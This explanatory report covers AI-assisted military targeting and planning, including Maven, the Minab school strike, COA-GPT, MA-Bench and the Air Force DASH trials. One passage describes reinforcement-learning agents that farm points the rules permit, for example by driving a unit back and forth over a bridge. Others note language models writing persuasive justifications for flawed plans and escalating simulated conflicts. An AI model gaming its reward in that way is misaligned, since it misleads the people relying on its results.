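Reports are easily duplicated by accident. The drone operator telephones the coastguard about the flag, a clerk there types "possible raft sighted" into a log, and the fusion software reads the log as a new report. The clerk would have typed the same words whether the spot was a raft or a seal, so the entry should not change the probability that it is a raft. Software that treats the entry as independent evidence will show 90 per cent, so the officer will expect one in ten spots marked this way to be a mistake, when in fact five in ten will be.

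Much evidence is only partly independent. Two cameras of the same model, for example, may both mistake the same seal for a raft. If the second camera repeats the first one's answer half the time and judges independently the other half, its agreement is only about 1.7 times as likely when there is a raft as when there is none, and the probability of a raft rises from 50 to 63 per cent. A supplier's accuracy figure for each camera would not show how much their answers depend on each other. Even for one camera, the ratio cannot be worked out from an overall accuracy of 60 per cent, because that figure does not show how often the software flags a raft where there is none.

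The usual remedy is to give each original observation an identifier that stays with every copy, so the software counts it only once. This is harder when intelligence agencies remove source names before sharing a report. If the software cannot tell whether two reports share an origin, it can use a more cautious rule called covariance intersection, which does not assume they are independent. For the raft's position along a single line, this rule keeps the more precise report. It would place the raft four kilometres north with an error of one kilometre, instead of 4.8 kilometres north with an error of 0.9. The staff would lose a little precision if the reports were independent, but would avoid false confidence if they shared an origin.

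### The Maven Smart System

The best-known military fusion system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. Palantir, a U.S. data company, is its main software supplier. According to CSIS, the version used by U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models label possible targets in the video with yellow boxes, and analysts are supposed to check the labels.

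Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, says analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says people were moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Putting everything on one map removes much of that work, but analysts will do more analysis only if managers let them spend the time they save on checking.

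Once a user selects a possible target, Maven also recommends units to strike it, ranked by criteria such as distance, time and fuel. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Stanley said it also generates courses of action, including which munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Language models let users query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. These functions have run on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

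Probasco writes that, using Maven, roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. The comparison comes from exercises in which units practised finding targets and fired live rounds at some of them. Probasco interviewed people involved with the system and watched one exercise in June 2023, but gives no data or source for the claim and does not define "performance".

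The two headcounts may also cover different groups, since the 2,000 seems to include everyone who supported the cell and the 20 only those in it. At least 21 companies helped to build Maven, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. A fair comparison would include those engineers, along with the people who ran the satellites and trained the vision models. Maven probably does save a lot of labour, since it replaces so much copying by hand, but these headcounts don't establish a hundredfold gain.

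Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped units would eventually make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

Maven has since spread beyond the corps. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 users in 2026, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO allies use it too, and some had already joined an exercise with it in 2023. Maven can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance, so allies can work on one map without seeing everything. These restrictions are necessary, but two allies who see different parts of the data may not notice that they are repeating each other's reports.

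In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) describes the initial strikes as drawing on lists chosen beforehand. Much of the checking should therefore have happened before the war began, and the first day's figure does not show that anyone found and checked 1,000 targets in a day.

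### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one U.S. missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, in a record last updated on 8 October. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The evidence that the missile was American is largely public. Just Security, a U.S. law and policy site, notes that Bellingcat investigators traced a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door on the same day. Weapons experts found pictures of missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have that weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the strike and the rescue, and reviewed about 40 public satellite images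 from the past 25 years.

The building had once been part of the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that a fair amount of public information indicated that it was a school. Anyone who compared old images with new ones could have seen the change.

How the school came to be on a target list is less certain, because that account rests mostly on unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gave the same explanation, and sources told The Washington Post (2026) much the same. Because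 all three reports describe the same inquiry, they are good evidence of what it had found at that stage, but they do not independently confirm that it was right.

In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 13 July, 25 senators summarised press accounts that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the database staff used to develop targets. If this is accurate, it was a failure of association, because neither software nor staff linked two records about the same building.

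Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. A reviewer who reads the same old record adds no new evidence, just as the coastguard clerk adds none to the drone's flag. Five approvals based on one old photograph therefore count as one observation, though they may look like repeated confirmation. Semafor makes a similar point, that someone who saw only the old file had no obvious reason to question the military label.

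Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the warnings were part of the platform that staff used to develop targets.

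If these accounts are right, recording the age of the data was not enough, because commanders could approve the target anyway. A stricter system would have withheld the target until somebody had examined a recent image. This would have taken time, but the senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Another check was probably feasible for a fixed building on a list drawn up in advance.

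The role of AI is still disputed. Semafor's sources blamed people, and Just Security reported that the inquiry was considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system, or both, though officials thought the system an unlikely cause. By November, O'Connor was listing over-reliance on AI among the causes given in press reports, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Reviewers may well have trusted the system's output too much, but the wrong label was years old and could also have misled staff working on paper.

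Software can still make such a label more dangerous because it lets a staff handle more targets, and if checking does not keep pace, more attacks will rely on old labels. Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. One obvious feature to request would be automatic comparison of old and new satellite images.

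*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026). Neither answer settles much, because Maven could have worked as designed and still passed on a wrong label, and a person who approves a target can check only the information available.

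The Pentagon has published very little. As of June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with U.S. strikes on the base, according to Airwars, and had not formally admitted harming civilians. Investigators reportedly submitted their report in April, but according to O'Connor, the findings were still unreleased on 26 November. A U.S. official told Cohen that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report, though he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by U.S. forces might have been the cause.

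The delay has also held up a third-stage damage assessment, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence that analysts normally carry out after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered one by early July, and that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while strikes on Iran continued. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this assessment. Either way, commanders who were still choosing targets could not learn from the interviews.

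Kaine asked the defence secretary in July how analysts formally report doubts about a target and what review follows. The answers matter beyond the school's case because other analysts may have left notes in the same unconnected tool.

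## Generating and comparing courses of action

Once the rescue staff has a map, it must state the problem precisely and then think of ways to solve it. Software can help with both, but a mistake in stating the problem affects every option. If nobody notes that the boat will pass beyond radio range, a program may write ten plans that all lack a relay drone.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the first of these tasks. The models read ten to twelve documents on each of ten invented crises and wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words. Military planners drew up 1,257 items for marking the briefs, including points that a brief should make and mistakes it should avoid, and another language model did the marking. The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. On average, the briefs included 58 per cent of the required points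 that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that a planner would have to infer.

About six in ten failures were omissions. In one crisis, a table in the documents named seven partner governments, but a brief that cited the table three times wrote only "willing regional partners". An officer who checks that phrase for errors will find none, so the officer also has to ask what is missing. The models did worst at listing what the commander still needed to find out and which decisions lay ahead. They also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

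The scores don't show whether a human staff would do better, because planners wrote no briefs for comparison. Each brief would have taken a team a week or more. The marking is also uncertain. When a majority of the four human planners agreed on a verdict, the marking model gave the same verdict 78 per cent of the time, and the planners often disagreed among themselves.

Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) describes a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that used language models for mission analysis and orders in an April exercise, while its staff wrote the courses of action themselves. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, explained that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". This is an experienced officer's judgement, and Bell described no comparison between machine plans and staff plans. Small Wars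 Journal describes an experiment at the Army's staff college that led to similar advice, that AI speeds up the text-heavy parts of mission analysis but people must check the realism and graphics of its output and make the final judgement.

### Calculating the best plan

Mathematical optimisation is the oldest way for a machine to propose a plan. Someone writes down the choices, a formula that scores each combination of them, and the limits that no plan may break. A program called a solver then finds the combination with the best score within those limits.

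Suppose two drones can each search for three hours, which makes six drone-hours in total. The raft is in the northern box with a probability of 60 per cent and in the southern box with a probability of 40 per cent. One drone would need four hours to cover either box once. Real search patterns overlap, so each extra hour finds less than the hour before, and a standard formula for this gives:

chance of finding the raft = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/4)) + 0.4 × (1 − e^(−s/4))

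*n* and *s* are the hours spent in the north and south, which must add up to six, and *e* is about 2.718. Sending both drones north for the whole time gives a 47 per cent chance. The best split, about 3.8 hours in the north and 2.2 in the south, gives 54 per cent. Many people would send both drones to the likelier box, so the calculation is useful even in a problem this small.

A solver can handle hundreds of limits at once, and for many kinds of problem it can prove that no other plan scores better. But the proof covers only the goals and limits written into the formula. The formula above doesn't require a drone to relay the boat's radio, so the solver assigns both to searching. The highest-scoring plan also tends to sit right at a limit. If drones must land with 10 per cent of their fuel, a solver that is minimising time may plan for one to land with exactly 10 per cent, and a headwind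 would then leave it with too little. The usual remedy is to add a margin, and someone has to choose its size.

This approach also assumes that one computer knows where every vehicle is, although vehicles can divide the work among themselves without a central planner.

### Searching through a simulator

Some problems don't fit into a formula, because the result depends on a long chain of events. A program can instead try plans in a simulator. It needs a starting position, a list of allowed moves, rules for what happens after each move, and a score for the outcome.

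The program picks a move for each vehicle, simulates the next half hour, picks again and scores the result. It cannot try every sequence. Four vehicles with five possible moves each have 625 joint moves at every step, which makes about 60 quadrillion sequences over six steps. A common method, Monte Carlo tree search, spends most of its runs on opening moves that have scored well so far and a few on the others. This can find a useful order of events that a staff would have missed, such as launching the relay drone late so that its battery lasts until the boat comes back into range.

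Typical errors come from the simulator. If it leaves out the time a drone needs to turn, the program will rank plans full of sharp turns too highly. Luck also distorts the results. Suppose 100 plans would each succeed half the time, and the program simulates every plan ten times with random weather. The chance that at least one plan succeeds nine or more times is about two in three. The program would rank that plan first and report a success rate of at least 90 per cent, although the plan is no better than the other 99. Simulating the winner again with new random weather would expose this and take little computing time.

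### Learning from simulated practice

Reinforcement learning also uses a simulator, but it produces a trained program instead of a single plan. The program, usually called an agent, starts with nearly random moves. It gains points for good results and loses them for bad ones, and after each round an algorithm makes the moves that earned points more likely. After training, the agent can choose moves almost instantly.

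Training these agents takes many simulated battles. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) reports that the best earlier agent for one army scenario needed 112,000 of them, even though it started from a human demonstration. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that such agents are tied to the situations, moves and rewards their designers defined, and may do badly when a new vehicle is introduced or the forces start in different positions. For example, an agent trained with two drones may be of little use to a headquarters that adds a third.

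The points are another source of error, because the agent learns to collect them by any means the rules permit. In the army scenario, a unit earned 10 points for advancing across a bridge and lost 10 for retreating over it. Without that penalty, an agent could have collected points by driving a unit back and forth. The same rules gave 10 points for destroying an enemy unit and took away 10 for losing a friendly one. An even exchange of losses therefore scored zero, which many commanders would not accept.

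### Language models and COA-GPT

A planner can give a language model the mission, the available forces and some doctrine in ordinary text, and the model writes a plan without a formula or practice in a simulator. It can account for a commander's wishes that haven't been expressed as numbers, and it can adapt to an additional drone as soon as someone mentions it.

The U.S. Army's research laboratory developed COA-GPT, an early system of this kind. It sends OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a prompt containing the mission, the positions of all units, and a description of the terrain. In the test, that description covered a river and the coordinates of its four bridges. The only doctrine in the prompt is a few sentences naming the main forms of manoeuvre and the basic tasks in attack and defence. The model must order each friendly unit either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or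 to attack a particular enemy unit. A person can then ask for changes in plain English, and the model rewrites the plan.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where sixteen friendly units had to cross a river and take an objective from seventeen enemy units. They generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Without any human advice, the text-only version beat the earlier reinforcement-learning agents on average. A version that also received a satellite image with the units marked on it only matched those agents. After two rounds of human advice, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert.

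These results are weaker than they look. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give much the same result, and the 50 runs per version are closer to five independent tests. The advice to the model also specified which bridge the scout should hold and how to divide most of the remaining force, so a person supplied a good part of the improved plan.

COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because its units kept their opening orders for the whole battle, while the human expert and the trained agents could issue new ones throughout. The test therefore doesn't separate the quality of a plan from the ability to react. A rescue boat that gets one order at 03:30 and none afterwards would be at a similar disadvantage, even if the order was good.

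COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds, or in a few minutes with human advice. The paper contrasts this with the 112,000 practice battles used to train an agent, but that training happens before a mission, and the trained agent also responds quickly. COA-GPT's advantage is that it needs no retraining when the forces or the terrain change, although the paper tests only one scenario. Goecks and Waytowich did not compare the system with a human staff on the same planning task. Air Force trials later made that kind of comparison.

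The Army has kept developing the system. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), it was part of a large experiment at Fort Irwin in July 2026, and leaders can now direct it by drawing on a shared map. This is sensible because a line on a map conveys a route better than a paragraph does. The article promises planning in seconds instead of hours or days, but gives no results.

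Huang and colleagues list errors typical of language models: conflicting orders, plans that use more resources than exist, physically impossible movements and unjustified confidence. In U.S. Army War College experiments reported in Military Strategy Magazine, language models lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning, and memory beyond the text they could take in at once. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, repeated a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason. If a staff gets different plans from the same request, it cannot tell from the text alone which is better.

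Engineers can work around some of these weaknesses. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, Zhang and Li (2025) had language models write reports on simulated battles but gave them separate programs for the calculations. A planning model could similarly call a map program to check whether a hill blocks a radio signal. That would answer part of Bell's objection, although the model would still have to call the program whenever it was needed.

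### The 2026 architecture and a tested successor

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, April 2026) describes how all these methods might fit together. Two of its three authors work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. In their design, a language model reads the order from the higher headquarters and extracts the tasks. Other programs build a terrain map in layers, such as roads, rivers, high ground and weather.

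The design then estimates where the enemy is. A model trained on enemy doctrine places units where the doctrine would put them, adjusts their positions to fit the real terrain, and corrects them after each sighting. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, a distinction that fused pictures often lose. But the estimated positions will be wrong if the enemy departs from its doctrine, and a later stage that treats estimated units as observed will base its plans on unconfirmed positions.

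Next, the system generates friendly options and simulates each one against the most likely enemy course of action. It ranks them by chance of success, expected damage and reliability. Park and colleagues say it must also explain where each option gains or loses, so that the commander can judge the recommendation. They report no test of the whole system. They also say secrecy makes it hard to know how far other countries have got.

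Two of their assumptions look weak. They want mission analysis to be the most precise stage, but current language models leave out a lot at that stage. They also think that current AI could generate every possible option, given good data on routes and forces. AI could perhaps list every broad outline for a small unit, but even four search vehicles have far too many detailed plans to list.

Huang and colleagues, at Zhengzhou University in China, built and tested a smaller system a month later. It splits the work among several language-model programs, which explore routes, assess the situation and assign actions. If a plan breaks fixed rules, a check rejects it and the system tries again. In simulation, this raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut costs by 41.7 per cent compared with using one language model to produce the whole plan in a single step. That is a weak baseline, so the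 result supports dividing and checking the work more than it supports machine planning in general.

### Which checks a machine can make

In a Marine Corps University lesson on planning, each option must meet two sets of criteria. The commander chooses one set, which might cover speed, casualties or political considerations. The other is the fixed list of five that the rescue staff also uses. Software can do part of the checking for each of these five.

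| An option must be | Meaning | What software can verify | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | It would accomplish the mission | Every listed task appears in the plan | Whether the list captures what the commander wants |
| Feasible | Time, space and resources allow it | Distances, fuel, radio range, double bookings | Whether the data are right and the crews are fit |
| Acceptable | The result justifies the cost and risk | Estimated losses stay below a set limit | Where to set the limit |
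| Distinguishable | It differs significantly from the others | Differences in routes, tasks and timing | Which differences matter |
| Complete | It says who does what, where, when and in what order | Every vehicle has an order, a place and a time | Whether the plan needs something nobody listed |

Feasibility is the easiest criterion to automate because much of it is arithmetic. If the boat does 20 knots and the raft is 50 nautical miles away, the trip takes two and a half hours, so a few lines of code can reject a plan that allows two. Acceptability is the hardest. A program can estimate a 15 per cent chance of losing a drone, but it cannot work out from the map whether the chance of finding a survivor justifies that risk.

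The model that wrote a plan should not also be the one to check it. COA-GPT's prompt instructed the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any plan, so the explanation is weak evidence that the plan meets these criteria. The prompt also gave the model a sample plan to imitate. That sample used a command that was not on the permitted list and, in another line, addressed an aircraft's order to an infantry unit. A simple rule-checker would have caught both errors, which a busy officer could easily have missed.

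*Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025), a planning guide by a retired army major, proposes a numerical test for suitability. A plan passes once it has reduced the risks enough that success is more likely than failure. Software could apply this test, but a simulator or an expert would have to supply the probability, and a small error, such as estimating 51 per cent instead of 49, could pass a plan that should fail.

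### Two vehicles and three weights

If several options pass all five checks, the staff has to choose among them. A common method is to score each option on several measures and add up the scores, giving more weight to the measures that matter more.

Suppose the raft has drifted close to a neighbouring country's waters, where patrols have jammed drones before. The staff wants a search vehicle that arrives soon, avoids detection and uses little fuel. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an experiment in which people chose between unmanned vehicles, used the same three measures. To make the measures comparable, software normalises each to a scale from 0 to 1, where lower scores are better.

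| Vehicle | Time | Detectability | Fuel | Total at 60/30/10 | Total at 50/40/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A in rain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

With weights of 60 per cent for time, 30 for detectability and 10 for fuel, vehicle A's total is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.53. Vehicle B's total is 0.57, so the software recommends A, because a lower total is better. If the staff moves ten percentage points from time to detectability, the totals swap and the software recommends B. Rain that slows only A also favours B, even at the original weights.

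The choice of weights includes a judgement about how long the people in the raft should wait. Suppose a time score of 1 stands for 100 minutes, and detectability is the chance that a patrol notices the vehicle. Vehicle A arrives in 40 minutes with an 80 per cent chance of being noticed, while B takes 70 minutes with a 30 per cent chance. Weights of 60 for time and 30 for detectability make B's better concealment worth 25 minutes of waiting, which is less than the 30 extra minutes it takes. Weights of 50 and 40 make it worth 40 minutes. Few officers would notice that difference in a settings menu, but most would have an opinion if asked how many minutes they would wait to halve the risk of losing the drone to jamming.

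The scale is another hidden choice. If a programmer sets a time score of 1 to mean 200 minutes, both time scores halve. At the original weights, A's total becomes 0.41 and B's 0.36, so B wins even though the vehicles and weights haven't changed.

Adding up scores also ignores deadlines. If the people in the raft can survive only another hour, B arrives too late, yet its 70 minutes count only as a moderate disadvantage that better concealment can offset. Options that miss the deadline have to be ruled out before scoring starts.

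Someone has to choose the weights, and published methods give little guidance on how. In the vehicle experiment, the weights were set in advance for each mission. Brender says that risks to the mission should always weigh more than risks to the force, but leaves the amounts to the planner. The method also leaves out anything that planners can't count, such as public sentiment. This simplifies the comparison, but effectively gives those factors a weight of zero.

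Zhang and Li graded their machine-written battle reports 30 per cent on accuracy, 30 on practicality, 20 on completeness and 20 on attractive layout. A good layout could therefore make up for the points a report lost by omitting important findings. There may have been a reason for this weighting, but a reader could not tell what it was from the final grade alone.

Planners can test how much a recommendation depends on such choices by changing one input at a time, which is called sensitivity analysis. With fuel's weight fixed at 10 per cent, A and B tie when time has a weight of 55 per cent. At the original weights, they also tie if A arrives about seven minutes late. The duty officer would learn much more from a screen that showed "A is better unless it loses seven minutes" than from one that showed "A: 0.53, B: 0.57", and would be more likely to check the weather forecast.

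### Expected value and regret

Because of the rain, the staff also has to choose before it knows how conditions will turn out. The earlier choice between two positions for the raft shows this problem more clearly. The raft is 60 per cent likely to be at the northern position, and a wrong guess adds 80 minutes. Suppose the boat can also head for a point in between, which adds 45 minutes wherever the raft is.

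| Boat heads for | Delay if the raft is north | Delay if the raft is south | Expected delay | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 min | 80 min | 32 min | 80 min |
| South | 80 min | 0 min | 48 min | 80 min |
| Midpoint | 45 min | 45 min | 45 min | 45 min |

North has the best expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available in that situation. A planner who wants to minimise the worst regret would choose the midpoint.

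Expected value works well when the probabilities are sound and the staff faces similar choices often, because bad luck in one search evens out over many. Regret is useful when the probabilities are mostly guesses, as they often are when an opponent is involved. But it does not take probabilities into account even when they are reliable. If the raft were 99 per cent likely to be north, a staff using regret would still send the boat to the midpoint and almost certainly waste 45 minutes.

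Regret also depends on which options are listed. If going south is removed, the midpoint becomes the best available choice when the raft is south. The worst regret for going north then falls to 35 minutes, while the worst regret for the midpoint stays at 45, so the rule now selects north. Adding or removing an option that the rule would never select can therefore change the result. This is awkward when software writes the list, because the recommendation may depend on whether the program happened to include a poor plan.

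Both rules compare delays, but in a rescue the chance of survival may be the right measure. If the people in the raft can survive a 50-minute delay but not an 80-minute one, going to the midpoint saves them wherever they are, while going north saves them only 60 per cent of the time. If they can survive only 30 minutes, going to the midpoint never saves them, and going north is clearly better. Before choosing a decision rule, the staff should ask the doctor how long the people can survive.

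### Ten plans that are really one

Most ways of generating options can fill a list with near copies of one plan. In the drone calculation, any split that puts 3 to 4.5 hours in the north comes within one percentage point of the best, so a solver's ten best plans may be the same plan with slightly different times. In simulator search, the best sequences often share their opening moves. Ten answers from one language model come from the same prompt and training, so they tend to repeat the same idea in different words. Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT by asking for one plan at a time, so their results don't show whether a set of its plans would have differed.

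Brender describes staffs that habitually prepare the option the commander wants and add two "throwaways" to make up the usual three. Software can produce throwaways much faster, and they may look more convincing.

Near copies are a problem because they fail together. Suppose three plans each have a 70 per cent chance of being workable. If they rely on different assumptions and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 97 per cent. If all three rely on the beacon's position being right, and so succeed or fail together, the chance is still 70 per cent. Brender notes that rejected options can serve as backup plans, but a backup that relies on the same beacon is of little use when the beacon's position is wrong.

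Software can measure how different two plans are and discard one if they are too similar. A crude measure may treat two routes as different because they pass on opposite sides of a sandbank, so it helps to compare the plans' assumptions as well. Brender proposes listing several ways of dealing with each major risk and building a plan around each. For the loss of radio contact, the staff could use a drone as a relay, give the boat a route it can follow without contact, or borrow a ship as a forward radio station. These plans would differ in ways that matter, though some may be much worse than the best one. A program that must produce three different plans may have to include a bad one, which it should label as such.

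### Simulating the opponent

Unlike the sea in a search problem, an opponent responds to a plan, but many simulators don't model this. In COA-GPT's test, the enemy ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and fired when someone came into range, and the enemy aircraft flew the same patrol every time. A good result therefore shows only that a plan works against that one routine. Huang and colleagues compare such tests to one-sided target practice. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge this limit of COA-GPT's test and want future simulations to include an enemy with its own plans.

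In cyber defence, testing against a scripted opponent can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose the port's network team plans to cut off a hijacked account at once. The simulated intruder always keeps trying the same account, and the plan stops it in 95 per cent of runs. But if four in ten real intruders hold a second stolen account, and the plan stops only a fifth of these, its true success rate is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20, or 65 per cent. A slower plan that first traces every account the intruder holds might stop 80 per cent of both kinds of intruder. It would rank second in the scripted test, although it would stop more real intruders.

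Huang and colleagues therefore gave their simulated opponent a model that predicts where the most important units will go and directs its defences there. Compared with a rule-based opponent, it increased the average suppression rate, their measure of how far the opponent held a plan back, by 31.8 per cent. This harder test can reveal weaknesses that an easier one misses, but it does not show that real opponents behave this way. A simulated opponent that predicts too well would lead planners to reject any plan that relies on surprise, including some that would have worked.

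Testing plans only against the most likely enemy response, as Park and colleagues propose, can also mislead. If that response is 40 per cent likely and five others share the rest, the test ignores a 60 per cent chance that the enemy does something else. The staff could instead test each plan against all six responses and look for the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan against the same response. This still fails if the enemy's actual response is not among the six.

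A language model can suggest responses that nobody has scripted. Johansson and Riihonen see some value in its unpredictability, because real adversaries don't always act logically either. They also warn that language models produce nonsense, handle complicated scenarios poorly and have escalated simulated conflicts out of proportion. If the same model writes the plan and plays the opponent, it may miss the same weakness in both roles, which would make the plan seem safer than it is.

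The U.S. Army's staff college has tried having people check AI-generated enemy reactions before they are used in a plan. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents the college's use of language models in wargaming as a way to make the analysis of options faster, deeper and more rigorous. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, shows student officers meeting to review and validate the AI's enemy reactions at a November 2025 exercise. Such a review can remove foolish reactions, but it is less likely to supply a clever one that the AI missed. Officers would have a better chance of finding it if they wrote down the reactions they expected before they saw the AI's.

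## Measuring the speed and quality of machine plans

A headquarters that lets software write its options needs to know whether those options are better than the ones its own staff would write. The U.S. Air Force has tested this by giving people and software the same kinds of problem. It held three trials in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), and combined their tasks in a larger trial, MASH, in May 2026. Companies and an Air Force team wrote the software. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, used it in simulations in Las Vegas.

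| Trial | Task | Software teams | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | 4 companies, 1 Air Force | United States, Canada |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | 6 companies, 1 Air Force | United States |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | 6 companies, 1 Air Force | United States, Canada, United Kingdom |
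| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 6 companies, 1 Air Force | U.S. Air Force and Space Force |

Most of the published results come from articles by Deb Henley of the Air Force's public affairs staff and from interviews with the officers in charge. These sources give headline figures but not the individual problems, plans or scores.

### Sevenfold, sixteenfold, four-hundredfold

In DASH-1, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Henley gives only ratios, so a decision may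 have gone from seven minutes to one, which would matter much more to the rescue staff than going from seventy seconds to ten.

Published figures for the speed-up in DASH-2 range from 16-fold to 400-fold. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, says that staff wrote three options in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. By those numbers, the software responded 120 times faster and produced 400 times as many options per second, and Breaking Defense used the second figure. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave the 16-fold figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. A 16-fold speed-up would reduce 16 minutes to one minute, which might include the time a person needed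 to read the list, but Ohlund did not say what the figure covered.

The accounts also differ on quality. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on par with human performance. The general said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both statements can be true, because the software could match the staff's error rate and still produce more bad options by writing more of them. If 70 per cent of options are valid in both cases, a staff that writes three produces about one bad option, and software that writes ten produces three. But Breaking Defense also describes the general as confident that later versions could get the error rate "back down", which suggests that it had risen.

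The accounts may also describe slightly different tasks. Henley and DefenseScoop say the software had to pick the best available weapon system for a known target. The general described detailed courses of action for striking a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons, which is harder because one aircraft cannot be in two places at once. However, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the complicated cases needed several aircraft, a supporting intelligence plane and a data link. A "match" could therefore amount to a small plan, which would make the two tasks more similar.

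Henley adds that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The developers would need to test the change on new problems to confirm this, because a fix designed around known mistakes will nearly always appear to work on them.

### 97 per cent against 48

DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce their courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent.

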